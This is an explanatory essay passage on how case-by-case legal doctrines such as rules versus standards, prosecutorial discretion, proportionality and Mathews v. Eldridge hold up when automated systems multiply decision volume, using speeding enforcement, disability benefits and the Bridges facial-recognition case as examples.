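# Case-by-Case Law and Machine-Scale Decisions

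## How law decides case by case, and why that takes time

Many legal questions have no answer until somebody has looked at the facts of one person's case. A prosecutor who could prove an offence still has to decide whether to charge it, and a benefits officer has to read a medical file before stopping a payment. *Individual consideration* is this attention to one person's facts where the law requires it. The doctrines that require it developed when people made all the decisions and could make only a limited number each year. Software now makes some of those decisions, and AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves towards a given goal) can make or trigger many more. Whether case-by-case law still works with millions of cases depends partly on the law and partly on the time that decisions take.

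### One speeding driver

Suppose an English driver is taking a child who cannot breathe properly to hospital at two in the morning, and passes a police officer at 44 mph in a 30 mph zone. The officer has to notice the car and decide whether to stop it. *Guidance on the Enforcement and Disposal of Speeding Offences* (Hatton, 2025), written for the National Police Chiefs' Council, through which UK forces coordinate, lists what the officer can do after hearing the driver's explanation. The officer can take no further action, give words of advice, file a report so that a back office decides, offer a speed awareness course, issue a fixed penalty (a fine and three points on the licence), or start the process that ends in a court summons. In Hatton's table of thresholds for a 30 mph zone, 44 mph is above the 42 mph limit for the course and below the 50 mph at which a summons becomes the normal outcome.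 The table therefore indicates a fixed penalty, but only if the officer thinks words of advice are not enough.

More decisions can follow the roadside stop. The driver can pay the penalty, or refuse it and ask for a hearing. A prosecutor can drop the case. Magistrates can convict but give a lighter sentence, since the Sentencing Council's *Speeding (Revised 2017)* (2017) lists a "genuine emergency" among the mitigating factors. After that the driver can appeal to the Crown Court.

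The emergency matters mostly to these later choices. Parliament exempted vehicles in use for fire, ambulance or police purposes from the speed limit, but a family car is unlikely to qualify. Since a court ruling in 2021, even volunteer Blood Bike motorcyclists do not. English courts recognise a narrow defence for people who break the law to avoid death or serious injury. If that defence does not apply, the driver has committed the offence, and the outcome depends on what officials choose to do about it. Each choice takes somebody's time, and most depend on information that only the driver has.

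### Rules, standards, discretion and balancing

The 30 mph limit is a *rule*, a legal command whose content lawmakers fix before people act. The duty to drive with reasonable care is a *standard*, a command whose content a decision-maker works out afterwards on the facts. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Kaplow (1992) distinguishes this difference in timing from how simple or complicated a law is, since people do confuse the two. A tax schedule with forty exceptions is still a rule. "Drive with reasonable care" is only four words long, but it leaves nearly all of its content to be worked out later. The costs of rules and standards therefore fall on different people at different times. The next section covers Kaplow's model of these costs.

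*Discretion* is a legal power to choose between lawful outcomes based on the individual case. The officer at the roadside has it even though the speed limit is clear, so replacing standards with rules does not by itself remove discretion. Authorities that want consistency often limit discretion with something like a rule, such as Hatton's thresholds. But Hatton concedes that publishing the thresholds has created a "pseudo speed limit", because many drivers now understand that nothing is likely to happen to them below 35 in a 30 zone. Forces may still prosecute below the thresholds, but they are then supposed to consider the circumstances of the individual offence.

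A *balancing test* requires the decision-maker to weigh competing interests instead of checking fixed conditions. For example, if police want to scan the faces in a crowd to find a few wanted people, a court applying the test weighs the intrusion on everyone else against the value of finding those few. No statute sets how much one interest counts against the other.

### Two tests for weighing

Two balancing tests recur in the case law on mass decisions. One is *proportionality*, the test of whether a measure that limits a right is justified by its aim and goes no further than it should. British courts take their version from *Bank Mellat*, in which an Iranian bank challenged a Treasury direction that had interrupted its business because of Iran's nuclear programme. The four questions appear in the Court of Appeal's *R (Bridges) -v- CC South Wales & ors* (2020), a case about police facial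 recognition:

1. Is the aim important enough to justify limiting a fundamental right?
2. Does the measure have a rational connection to that aim?
3. Could the authority have used a less intrusive measure without unacceptably compromising the aim?
4. Given all this, and the severity of the consequences, does the measure strike a fair balance between the rights of the individual and the interests of the community?

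An authority with a sensible purpose will usually get past the opening questions. In *Bridges*, nobody on appeal disputed the importance of the police's aim or its connection to the cameras, and the claimant's counsel made no argument about less intrusive alternatives, so the parties disputed only the fair balance. That question is also the least like a checklist, and the Court of Appeal called it "an exercise which calls for judgement". In *Bank Mellat*, the Supreme Court set the direction aside because the Treasury had not adequately justified singling out this one bank, a conclusion the court could reach only by looking at the particular bank.

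The American test concerns procedure: how much of a hearing does the government owe people before it takes something from them? It comes from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a 1976 decision of the US Supreme Court, whose full text is in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976). Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his physician and a psychiatric consultant, and concluded that his disability had ceased. He disagreed in writing. The payments stopped anyway, and he sued, arguing that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing with evidence *before* the cut-off and not only after it. The Court weighed three factors:

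1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk that the existing procedure takes that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of any additional safeguard;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguard would cost.

Eldridge lost. The Court compared his private interest with that of welfare recipients, who had been entitled to a prior hearing since *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) because they might otherwise have nothing to live on. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so the hardship of losing them was likely to be smaller, though the Court admitted it could be significant. On the risk of error, the Court thought written medical reports settled most disability cases well enough and oral testimony would add little. It weighed these against the government's interest, which included the burden of extra hearings, the payments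 to ineligible people while they waited, and the possibility that the money would come from deserving claimants, because welfare budgets are finite.

Unlike the four proportionality questions, the *Mathews* test openly includes the cost of deciding. The disability programme paid about 3.7 million people in fiscal 1974, and a hearing on demand for everyone whose benefits were about to stop would have been expensive. The Court also held that the risk of error should be judged by "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A claimant whose case depended on whether the agency believed him would therefore get the same paper procedure as everyone else. American law was thus already rationing individual attention, based on the typical case, decades before anyone proposed automating such decisions. This history is relevant when critics compare automation with a past in which everyone supposedly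 got a hearing.

### Enough evidence, and worth prosecuting

*Prosecutorial discretion* is an enforcer's power to charge, warn or decline to prosecute, even where it can prove an offence. In England and Wales, prosecutors exercise it through a two-stage test set out in the Crown Prosecution Service's *The Code for Crown Prosecutors*. The police apply the same principles to cases they charge themselves.

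At the evidential stage, the prosecutor asks whether there is a realistic prospect of conviction, meaning that an objective, impartial and reasonable court would be more likely than not to convict. A case that fails this test must stop, however serious it is. At the public interest stage, the prosecutor asks whether the case should go ahead. The Code's seven questions cover the seriousness of the offence, the suspect's culpability, the harm to the victim, the suspect's age and maturity, the impact on the community, whether prosecution is a proportionate response, and whether sources of information need protection. The weight of each factor depends on the facts, and one factor can outweigh several on the other side. Prosecutors may consider the cost of the case, but may not decide on cost alone.

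Prosecution is still the usual outcome when there is enough evidence, but the Crown Prosecution Service is explicit that it has never been automatic. Scotland has confirmed the same structure. Its revised code, in force since 22 June 2026, adds a realistic prospect of conviction to the older requirement of legally sufficient evidence and keeps the public interest test, according to the Scottish prosecution service's announcement, *Revised Prosecution Code published* (COPFS, 2026).

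For the driver on the way to hospital, the two stages depend on different facts. A reading from an approved speed device more or less settles the evidential stage, but the public interest argument rests entirely on the child in the back seat, whom the reading doesn't record. This matters for automation because machines have greatly reduced the work needed at the evidential stage without doing much for the public interest stage.

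### The ladder of review

A person who loses at first can usually ask the same body for an internal review, then go to a tribunal hearing, and then to court. Later stages tend to be slower and to re-examine less. In Eldridge's case, a physician and a disability evaluator made the first decision, largely from documents. He could have asked the state agency to reconsider, usually with different staff, and then had a hearing before an administrative law judge. Reconsideration took a median of two months and the hearing another ten or eleven. Next came an Appeals Council, which could choose whether to take the case, and finally a federal court. Officials considered the facts afresh at every stage within the administration, but the court had to accept factual findings supported by substantial evidence.

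A ladder of appeals like this only works if most people don't use it. Write N for the number of decisions an authority makes in a year (its *throughput*), c for the share that people challenge (the *contest rate*), and R for the number that reviewers can properly re-examine in that year (the *review capacity*). The system keeps up as long as N × c ≤ R. If N grows tenfold while R stays the same, the highest contest rate the system can handle falls to a tenth of what it was. If people challenge a larger share than that, the queue lengthens or each case gets less attention.

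The opinion in the Social Security Administration's reprint allows a rough estimate of c. The two sides gave the Court very different reversal rates for the same programme. Of the reconsideration decisions that claimants appealed, 58.6% were reversed. Of all denials, 12.2% were reversed, or 3.3% not counting the agency's own reversals at reconsideration. If the 58.6% and 3.3% figures describe the same stream of cases, only about one denial in eighteen went beyond reconsideration (3.3 divided by 58.6 is roughly 0.056).

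None of these percentages is an error rate. The low ones are calculated as if every denial that nobody appealed were correct. The high one covers only people who chose to keep appealing, and some of them won on new evidence the first team never saw; fresh medical examinations took place in 30% to 40% of appealed cases. The Court treated the statistics as relevant but not controlling, which seems right, but nobody knew how many wrong initial decisions were never appealed.

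English traffic enforcement also depends on most drivers not insisting on a hearing. The Home Office's *Police powers and procedures* (2026) lists 2,934,790 recorded motoring offences for 2024, excluding those handled by London's Metropolitan Police. About 51% ended in a retraining course, 37% in a fixed penalty and 12% in court action. Fewer than 12% were contested, because the court cases include drivers who simply failed to respond. In 2025, Dorset Police made 44,476 course offers and 22,008 fixed penalty offers for speeding and referred 2,629 cases to court, about one for every 25 offers. Nationally, if one more driver in every hundred insisted on a hearing, the courts would receive about 29,000 more cases a year.

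### Three ways machines raise the volume

**Machines make the decisions.** Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, reported that more than sixty civilian agencies of the US federal government used over 150 predictive tools, some of them to find facts or to exercise enforcement discretion. Tools like these raise N directly. Cuéllar and Huq argue that human judgement moves to the designers, who settle the trade-offs before any particular person's facts exist. In the terms used above, discretion turns into something closer to a rule. One of their hypothetical examples is a program that selects refugees for resettlement, almost certainly built by engineers with little direct understanding of refugee life. The sections on automated benefit decisions and on content removal and insurance claims present the evidence on deployed systems. The section on legal duties to consider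 each case covers whether the law allows this, and the section on experiments with machines that apply legal standards covers how well the machines do it.

**Machines detect more cases to decide.** Cameras caught 98% of the 2.54 million speeding offences in the Home Office figures. Between 2011 and 2024, recorded motoring offences rose by 40% while traffic grew by 11%. Worse driving could explain some of the gap, but cameras probably contributed. Here too N rises, and each new case comes with nearly complete evidence of the offence but no information about the circumstances. Hatton acknowledges that cameras take no account of mitigating factors and that drivers can see this as unfair. The section on traffic cameras examines what happens to the discretion not to prosecute, and the section on balancing tests in court discusses facial recognition, where police scan thousands of people to find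 a handful.

**AI tools add to the claims that people must decide.** Someone who would once have let a refusal stand can now have a chatbot draft the appeal in minutes. This raises c and adds work at the higher levels of review, which are the slowest. Cuéllar and Huq hoped that such tools might help ordinary people whom the cost and complexity of litigation now discourage. Some of those people will have been wrongly refused, in errors that nobody counted, so the extra appeals should not all be treated as abuse. The section on AI-written claims and complaints gives the evidence on how many arrive and how good they are, and the section on heavy caseloads gives the evidence on what human reviewers do when cases arrive faster than they can read them.

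## Theories of why decision volume shapes law

The number of cases affects what kind of law is worth writing. Legal economists explained why long before anyone asked software to apply a legal standard. Their explanation depends on what each decision costs, so its conclusions change when that cost falls sharply.

### Rules, standards and frequency

Kaplow compares rules and standards by asking who has to work out what a law requires, and how often. Suppose a government wants factories to stop dumping dangerous chemicals. It can write a rule that lists the banned substances, or a standard that tells factories to dispose of waste with reasonable care.

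1. The rule costs more to write. Somebody has to study the chemicals and settle the hard cases in advance, but the government pays for this only once.
2. The standard costs more to use. Factory owners have to predict what a court will later call reasonable, perhaps with a lawyer's help, and the court has to study the chemical when a case arrives. These costs come back with every case.
3. Frequency therefore decides which is cheaper. If factories dump the same chemicals thousands of times a year, the savings on each case repay the cost of the list. If the problem comes up once a decade, most of the work on the list goes to waste.
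4. The rule is also more likely to change what factories do, because owners can find out cheaply what it requires before they act.

Some invented figures show how the third step works. An agency can write a detailed rule for 1,000,000 and apply it for 10 a case, or write a loose standard for 100,000 and apply it for 200 a case. For *n* cases the total costs are:

- rule: 1,000,000 + 10*n*
- standard: 100,000 + 200*n*

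The standard costs 900,000 less than the rule at the start but 190 more per case, so the totals are equal at about 4,700 cases (900,000 ÷ 190). At 1,000 cases, the standard costs 300,000 and the rule just over 1 million. At 100,000 cases, the standard costs 20.1 million and the rule 2 million.

If a machine can apply the standard for 11 a case, the standard's disadvantage against the rule falls to 1 per case and the break-even point moves to 900,000 cases. Nearly all of the argument for the rule came from the cost of having people apply the standard. An agency that expects half a million cases would once have saved money by writing a rule, but could now keep the standard.

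That result slightly overstates the machine's advantage because it leaves out the cost of building and testing the software, which belongs with the cost of writing the law. The figures also assume that the machine applies the standard as well as an official would, an assumption discussed in the section on experiments with machines. Finally, the figures measure only cost. If a rule catches harmless conduct, the large number of cases that makes it economical also multiplies its errors.

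### Human review brings the cost back

Some of the people who lose will challenge the decision. Suppose a human review costs 500, and people contest 5% of decisions under the standard but only 1% under the rule. A gap like this seems likely because a driver can more easily dispute whether a speed was reasonable than whether 44 is over a limit of 30. Review then adds an average of 25 to the cost of each decision under the standard and 5 under the rule.

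| Who decides | Rule, per case | Standard, per case | Break-even (cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials, no review | 10 | 200 | about 4,700 |
| Officials, with human review | 15 | 225 | about 4,300 |
| Machine applies the standard, no review | 10 | 11 | 900,000 |
| Machine applies the standard, with human review | 15 | 36 | about 43,000 |

When officials made the decisions, review hardly affected the choice between rule and standard, because its cost of 25 was small next to 200. When a machine decides, review accounts for 25 of the 36 that each case costs. Making the machine cheaper would therefore change very little. Even if it applied the standard for 10 a case, the same as the rule, the break-even point would rise only to 45,000. The cost of a standard in an automated system depends mainly on how many people complain and how long a person takes to handle each complaint.

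Besides paying for reviews, an authority has to find enough reviewers. Suppose an authority's software makes 10 million decisions a year. If people contest 2% of them and each review takes an hour, the reviews take 200,000 hours. A full-time reviewer works about 1,600 hours a year, so the authority needs 125 reviewers, which is a manageable size for an office.

If the software then makes 100 million decisions and the staff stays the same, reviewers receive two million contested cases and have six minutes for each. The authority could instead hire 1,125 more reviewers, or keep giving each case an hour and end the year with 1.8 million cases waiting. The same shortage of review time would occur if the number of decisions stayed at 10 million and the contest rate rose from 2% to 20%.

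Six-minute reviews also distort the cost comparison. A review that takes a tenth of the time costs about 50 instead of 500, which raises the break-even point from 43,000 to 300,000 cases. The standard then looks affordable again to a finance department, but only because each complainant gets a tenth of the attention, and the accounts don't show what the reviewers no longer notice. A court applying the *Mathews* factors might accept part of this, since the cost of procedure is one of them, but it would still have to ask how many mistakes a six-minute review misses.

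All of this assumes that people do the reviewing. If software could re-examine cases properly, review capacity could grow along with the volume. Whether the law would accept such a review depends partly on legal duties to consider each case, which another section covers. In practice, a reviewing program may also make the same mistakes as the program it checks.

### Protection by expense

Kaplow's comparison covers the cases that somebody decides, but many breaches of the law never reach a decision-maker because finding and pursuing them costs too much. Surden (2007), in *Structural Rights in Privacy*, argued that this expense can protect people much as a legal right does.

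Surden starts from the idea, made familiar by the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig, that law is only one of the things that regulate behaviour. Markets, social norms and physical or technical barriers also regulate it, and all of them work by making some conduct more burdensome. A fence is a deliberate barrier, but Surden is interested in the barriers that nobody designed, which he calls *latent structural constraints*. These are burdens that arise from the current state of technology and make some conduct too difficult to carry out widely. For example, people expect the contents of a closed bag to stay private, and no statute needs to forbid looking through the cloth from across the street because nobody can do it.

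The link to rights comes from Wesley Hohfeld, an early twentieth-century legal theorist, who defined one person's right by the duty of others to refrain from doing something. Surden reasons that if expense reliably makes others refrain, the person has something that works like a right, although no lawmaker granted it. This protection is less secure than a legal right, because a legislature has to repeal a statute, usually after some public argument, whereas a latent constraint disappears when somebody sells a cheaper device. Surden's main example was radio-frequency identification, which uses small tags to identify objects from a distance, but he expected the same pattern in other fields where cost had restrained people in place of law.

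Traffic enforcement looks like one of those fields. A driver doing 33 mph in a 30 mph zone at night was safe from a penalty mostly because no police force would pay an officer to stand there. Public bodies were protected too, because the effort of writing an appeal kept many refused claimants away from tribunals. No legislature created either protection, and tribunals lose theirs if a chatbot removes that effort.

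The theory rests on a difficult premise, that society *relied* on the expense rather than merely putting up with it. This is plausible for the closed bag but much less so for speeding, where Parliament arguably wanted everyone to obey the limit and the cost of officers prevented full enforcement. Surden's proposal allows for this. He accepts that latent constraints block harmless or even useful conduct along with the bad. He therefore asks policymakers to consider, before a technology spreads, whether they would have passed a law if the cost had not made one unnecessary, and then to restrict only the conduct they object to. The theory gives lawmakers a good question to ask, but the falling cost of enforcement does not by itself prove that anyone has lost something they were entitled to keep. Judges have faced a version of the question in surveillance cases, which the next section covers.

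### What people learn when nobody enforces

Expense also leaves a gap between the written law and the law people experience. Gilbert (2015), in *Insincere Rules*, gives the example of a 65 mph limit on a road where drivers pass at 74. Regular drivers there can work out roughly what speed the authorities will tolerate. Hatton's complaint about a "pseudo speed limit" describes the same thing in England.

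Almendares and Gilbert (2021), in *Enforcement and Learning Under Rules and Standards*, build a theory on what people can infer from such gaps. When a state doesn't enforce a rule, it shows fairly clearly how much enforcement it is capable of, and people can then break the rule to that extent with little risk. The state reveals less when it doesn't enforce a standard. If the law on Gilbert's road required only a "reasonable" speed, a driver who did 74 without a penalty couldn't tell whether the police considered 74 reasonable on a dry, empty road or had nobody available to stop cars. Some drivers would slow down because they were unsure.

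Almendares and Gilbert argue that replacing rules with standards can increase compliance, even though standards are supposed to be more expensive to enforce, because a standard hides how little the state can do. An understaffed authority might therefore prefer a vague law even for very common conduct, where Kaplow's cost comparison favours a rule.

The argument depends on people staying uncertain about what the authority tolerates, and automation could reduce that uncertainty in two ways. A company whose software files 10,000 claims a year sees 10,000 outcomes, while a driver sees only a few. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so the company's estimate of what the authority tolerates would be about a hundred times more precise than a guess from one claim. If the authority also applies the standard with a single program, its decisions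 contain less human variation, and outsiders can find the real threshold more easily. The benefit that Almendares and Gilbert describe would then shrink, and what remained would come mostly from individuals and small firms that can't run such tests.

### More of the same, or something new

In *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, McKenna and Hartzog (2026) think lawyers use the word "scale" too loosely, and they distinguish two meanings. "Scale is more" covers cases where more of an activity produces more of the same kinds of effects. The effects need not grow in proportion to the activity, and at some point the costs may begin to exceed the benefits. "Scale is different" covers cases where a new kind of effect appears beyond some level of activity. Their clearest example is vaccination. Each vaccination gives one person some protection, but herd immunity, where a disease can no longer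 spread, appears only when enough people have been vaccinated.

By this definition, the shortage of reviewers begins as a problem of "more". Two million appeals require the same kind of work as 200,000, and a large enough budget would pay for it. McKenna and Hartzog say that a tipping point in costs and benefits does not count as a difference in kind. But the line between a difference in degree and a difference in kind isn't sharp. Cutting a review from an hour to fifty minutes still leaves a review, but a reviewer who has only six minutes may not have opened the medical file. If the law requires individual consideration, the person has then not received it.

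They list four ways in which scale can be different, which they do not claim are complete. Each has some bearing on mass decisions:

- The affected population changes. Data about one group of people lets software judge others who share their characteristics but never supplied any data.
- New problems emerge. One delivery robot on a pavement is an annoyance, whereas hundreds can make the pavement unusable.
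- Old assumptions about costs and benefits fail. Asking for consent looks sensible for one website and becomes meaningless when everybody faces thousands of requests.
- Some remedies stop working. Individual lawsuits are of little use against automated misinformation.

The law already reacts to volume, sometimes to the disadvantage of the people harmed. McKenna and Hartzog point to the economic loss doctrine, under which American courts generally refuse compensation for purely financial harm that does not follow from injury to a person or property. The usual justification is that liability would otherwise become unmanageable for defendants and courts. Someone who causes financial loss to enough people can therefore avoid liability because there would be too many claims.

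The distinction matters in practice because it affects the choice of remedy. When scale only produces more of the same harm, adding reviewers or raising the penalty for each violation can be a sensible response. McKenna and Hartzog warn that lawmakers who think only in these terms may miss a new kind of harm, assign it to the wrong field of law, or act too late and through the wrong body. They do not treat this as a general argument for more regulation, because people and institutions sometimes adapt to a practice as it becomes common in ways that reduce the harm, which may leave less for the law to do. It is hard to tell early on which kind of scale is involved, and their categories are more useful for describing past cases than for predicting new ones.

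### One error, repeated

There is a strong argument that one effect, the same mistake made in every similar case, is different in kind. Suppose 10,000 people have surnames that two government databases spell differently, and any decision-maker, human or machine, has a 10% chance of misreading the mismatch as fraud. If 500 officials divide the files evenly, around 50 of them will make the mistake, harming about 1,000 people. If one program handles every file, the expected number of victims is still 1,000, but there is a 90% chance that nobody is harmed and a 10% chance that all 10,000 are.

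In the office with 500 officials, a refused applicant can apply again and will probably get someone who reads the file correctly, whereas the program will give the same answer again. But one correction to the program helps everybody, if somebody notices the pattern. If 2% of the 10,000 appeal, their 200 appeals may be scattered among two million others that reviewers read for six minutes each.

Creel and Hellman (2022), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, examine a related case, in which one *person* meets the same error at every employer or lender. They first argue that a single arbitrary decision usually does not wrong the person it affects. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but to complain of being wronged, a rejected applicant would have to assume that employers owe applicants a duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Creel and Hellman see no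 reason to think they do.

Their view changes when one program replaces thousands of employers who were each arbitrary in their own way. An applicant whom the program misjudges can't find work anywhere that uses it. Exclusion on that scale needs a justification, and an arbitrary criterion provides none. Competing programs don't help much if their makers trained them on the same data, because the programs are then likely to misjudge the same people.

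The wrong therefore lies in the repetition, and the remedy they propose is to reduce it. They imagine 1,000 applicants for a job, ten of them well qualified. One program picks nine of the ten and misses Juan, while another, equally accurate, misses Alice. If every employer uses the same program, either Juan or Alice never gets a chance. If the system chooses at random between the two programs for each decision, both will sometimes get through, at little or no cost to employers.

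This argument needs adjusting for public decisions. Creel and Hellman write about hiring and lending, where applicants have no general right to an accurate answer, and they accept that criminal justice is different. A claimant who meets the legal conditions for a benefit has a right to it, so even one arbitrary refusal is wrong. Random choice between programs also looks hard to defend in a welfare office, since two claimants with identical facts could get opposite results. The argument applies better to review, where a second look is most useful when it is independent of the first. Creel and Hellman observe that having people check a sample of a program's results is equivalent to adding a second method of classification. If the reviewers mostly follow the program's score, the benefit of a second method largely disappears.

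*Picking on the Same Person* (2022) measures how far errors coincide by dividing the observed share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share expected if they erred independently at their individual rates. If three agencies each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants independently, all three will wrongly refuse about 0.1%. If they share one program, all three wrongly refuse the same 10%, and the ratio is 100. Dividing by the expected share separates the tendency to fail the same people from ordinary inaccuracy.

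In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) dispute the claim that sharing an algorithm excludes more people. They argue that the number of jobs limits how many people get one. With 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether or not the employers share an algorithm. They also show that a shared algorithm doesn't necessarily make any particular person more likely to be excluded. With three candidates, two jobs and random rankings, each candidate has a one-in-three chance of getting no job either way.

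They concede, however, that the result changes if everybody above a fixed score succeeds, because several independent assessments then give each person several chances to pass. Many public decisions work this way. A disability benefit goes to everyone who meets the conditions, and a penalty can go to every driver over a threshold. Their strongest reply to Creel and Hellman therefore has the least force in much of public law. But several chances also let some people pass who should have failed, so variety among decision-makers has a drawback even there.

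In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that an algorithm can be more accurate for each employer individually and still lower the overall quality of hiring once all employers adopt it. In another paper, Hedden and Raghavan agree that a variety of algorithms can bring in more information, but add that one system combining them could do as well or better. The problem Kleinberg and Raghavan identified matters less for an agency that decides each claim separately, since its claimants are not competing for the same places. If a new program judges every file more accurately than the officials did, the agency makes fewer mistakes in total, even if the remaining ones fall repeatedly on the same people.

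### Precise commands for every situation

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, expect technology to remove the choice that Kaplow analysed. They predict a new form of law, the *micro-directive*, that would be as clear as a rule and as sensitive to circumstances as a standard. Lawmakers would set a general goal, and machines would use predictions to translate it into a huge catalogue of simple commands, one for each possible situation. A driver might see a speed limit that took account of rain, traffic and the condition of the car's brakes.

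In the cost model, this means that machines make rules cheaper to write as well as standards cheaper to apply. If the cost of writing the detailed rule in the earlier example falls from 1,000,000 to 200,000, and the costs of applying and reviewing decisions stay as they were with the machine, the break-even point drops from about 43,000 cases to about 4,800, almost where it stood when officials did everything. Whether cheap computing favours rules or standards therefore depends on whether machines reduce the cost of writing faster than the cost of deciding, and Casey and Niblett in effect predict that they will.

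Their prediction depends on lawmakers stating a goal precisely enough for a machine to translate. This may be possible for road speed, if a legislature is willing to say how many minutes of delay are worth one fewer serious injury. A balancing test has no such fixed trade-off, which is often why legislatures leave the balancing to courts. Somebody would have to choose the weights before any case arose, and Cuéllar and Huq pointed out that designers tend to make such choices in existing tools.

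The machine also needs the relevant facts. Before displaying a higher limit for the driver with the sick child, the car would need information about the child and a way to verify it. Sensors can detect weather and traffic far more easily than a driver's reasons for hurrying. More data would help, but collecting it would require surveillance, which Surden would presumably count as a separate loss.

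Precise commands would not remove the need for review either. Clear instructions should reduce disputes, perhaps by a lot. But if the contest rate fell from 2% to 0.2%, an authority making 100 million decisions a year would still receive 200,000 challenges. At an hour each, it would need the same 125 reviewers.

### Is consistency an improvement?

A more modest argument for automation is that it would make decisions more consistent, whether or not it leads to new forms of law. Human discretion is uneven, so two drivers with the same speed and the same excuse can get different results. Hedden and Raghavan consider greater consistency a more realistic benefit of algorithms than reduced bias, which many people doubt. They also argue that discrimination is easier to find when one algorithm is used, because outcomes follow directly from a single set of rankings rather than many. This is an advantage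 over 500 officials, each with private habits, but only if somebody has access to the program and a reason to check it.

Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that algorithms can behave non-deterministically, so consistency is not guaranteed. Even a perfectly repeatable program ensures only that the same inputs lead to the same output. Creel and Hellman explain that this falls short of treating like cases alike, because people are alike or different only in relation to some purpose. A tall man and a short woman who make widgets equally well are alike for a widget factory but not for a men's basketball team. If the factory's program favors tall applicants, it can do so with perfect consistency and still treat like cases differently.

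The argument from consistency therefore holds only if most of the variation between officials is noise. Some of it certainly is, and an official's mood or prejudice shouldn't affect anyone's penalty. But an officer may fine one driver for doing 44 mph and give another only words of advice because a child in the second car was struggling to breathe. In data that contains only speeds and outcomes, this looks like inconsistency. A program trained to remove such differences would remove mercy along with prejudice, unless someone had recorded the officer's reason.

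## Balancing tests in court when a measure touches thousands of people

Police cameras can scan thousands of faces in an afternoon, and for nearly everyone the scan is brief and has no consequences. If one of those people sues, a court has to decide whether to weigh the intrusion on that person alone or on everyone scanned. In *Bridges*, the leading English case, the judges weighed only the intrusion on the person who sued.

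### One claimant in a crowd

Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, said that South Wales Police had twice caught him on facial recognition cameras in Cardiff. The first time was on a busy shopping street on 21 December 2017, where police used a van to compare passers-by with watchlists of 919 people for eight hours. The software produced ten possible matches, two of them wrong, and the police made two arrests. The second time was outside a defence exhibition in March 2018, where the cameras picked out one person, who had made a bomb threat at the previous year's event. The software immediately deleted the biometric data of anyone it did not match. Over about 50 deployments in 2017 and 2018, the force may have scanned around 500,000 faces.

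Bridges's barrister, Dan Squires, argued that the lower court had struck the balance wrongly because it considered only the effect on Bridges. As a matter of common sense, he said, it should have counted everyone else at the two places too. The Court of Appeal disagreed, partly because Bridges had complained about two particular deployments and their effect on him. The judges accepted that if somebody challenges a general measure, such as a policy or a statute, it may well be right to assess the impact on everyone affected.

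They then gave an answer that did not depend on the framing. Weighing the effects on many people was "not a question of simple multiplication," they wrote in paragraph 143. The effect on each of the other passers-by was as negligible as the effect on Bridges, and an effect with very little weight could not become weightier just because other people experienced it too.

None of this affected the result. Bridges won because the force's documents left officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. The judges acknowledged that they did not strictly need to consider proportionality. Their remarks on it do not bind later courts, but lower courts tend to take such remarks seriously when they come from senior judges who heard full argument.

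The court was plainly right that a scan is no worse for Bridges because the camera also scanned the woman behind him. But Squires's argument only required the woman's scan to count as a second scan, and the court's remark about weight does not explain why it shouldn't.

### Comparing one person with a million

Suppose the police scan a million people, each scan does 0.01 units of harm to the person scanned, and the arrests and added safety are worth 500 units to the community.

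| Comparison | Harm | Benefit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's harm, whole benefit | 0.01 | 500 | passes |
| Everyone's harm, whole benefit | 10,000 | 500 | fails |
| One person's harm, one person's share of the benefit | 0.01 | 0.0005 | fails |

The second and third comparisons agree because each counts the same number of people on both sides. The scanning passes the balancing test only when a court weighs one person's harm against the benefit of scanning a million people. If the police in Cardiff had scanned only Bridges, who was not on a watchlist, they would have arrested nobody. The judges refused to multiply the harm by the number of people scanned, although the benefit they weighed it against already came from scanning all of them.

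The mixed comparison also becomes easier to pass as the measure grows. If each additional scan adds 0.0005 of benefit, scanning ten people produces 0.005, which is less than one person's harm of 0.01. Scanning 21 people produces 0.0105, which is enough to pass, and the margin widens with each further scan. The police could then justify scanning a city more easily than scanning a bus queue, which would be a strange result.

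The judges in *Bridges* treated the scan as an interference with the right to private life and described its impact as having very little weight, which is still more than none. Nobody has measured the harm of a scan, and a court might reasonably put it at zero, in which case the total harm would also be zero however many people were scanned.

### Reasons not to add

Individuals hold rights, and a court hearing a human rights claim has to decide whether the state wronged the person in front of it. Adding up everyone's inconvenience looks more like the cost-benefit analysis a government department does before adopting a policy.

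Adding up small interests can also hurt the people whom rights are supposed to protect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon imagined a man trapped under equipment at a television station, in severe pain. Rescuers could free him only by interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match. If the viewers' small disappointments add up, a large enough audience would make it right to leave him there until the match ended, but Scanlon thought it would be wrong however many people were watching.

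A public authority could do the same sum. London has about nine million residents. If facial recognition made each of them feel safer by 0.002 units, the total benefit would be 18,000 units. That would outweigh the 10,000 units of harm in the table and one man's wrongful arrest combined, even if the arrest counted as 5,000. If a court counts trivial burdens, it has equally good reason to count trivial benefits, and a government can usually find more beneficiaries than a claimant can find victims.

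Some philosophers take a middle position and add up small burdens only if each is serious enough to compare with the large one. On this view, a million brief scans could never outweigh preventing a rape, but a few hundred wrongful stops in the street might outweigh the arrest of one shoplifter. It is difficult to decide how serious a burden must be to count.

These are good reasons for a court not to add everything up, but they don't justify comparing one person's burden with everyone's benefit. A judge who weighed people one at a time would compare Bridges's claim with one other person's, perhaps that of the next victim of a man on the watchlist. The police might often win that comparison, because the victim has far more at stake. This seems the most defensible way to reach the result in *Bridges*, but the judges didn't give this reasoning.

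### The government's costs across all cases

American courts face a similar problem when they apply *Mathews v. Eldridge*. In that case, the Supreme Court added up the government's burden across all cases but described the private interest as what a typical recipient stood to lose.

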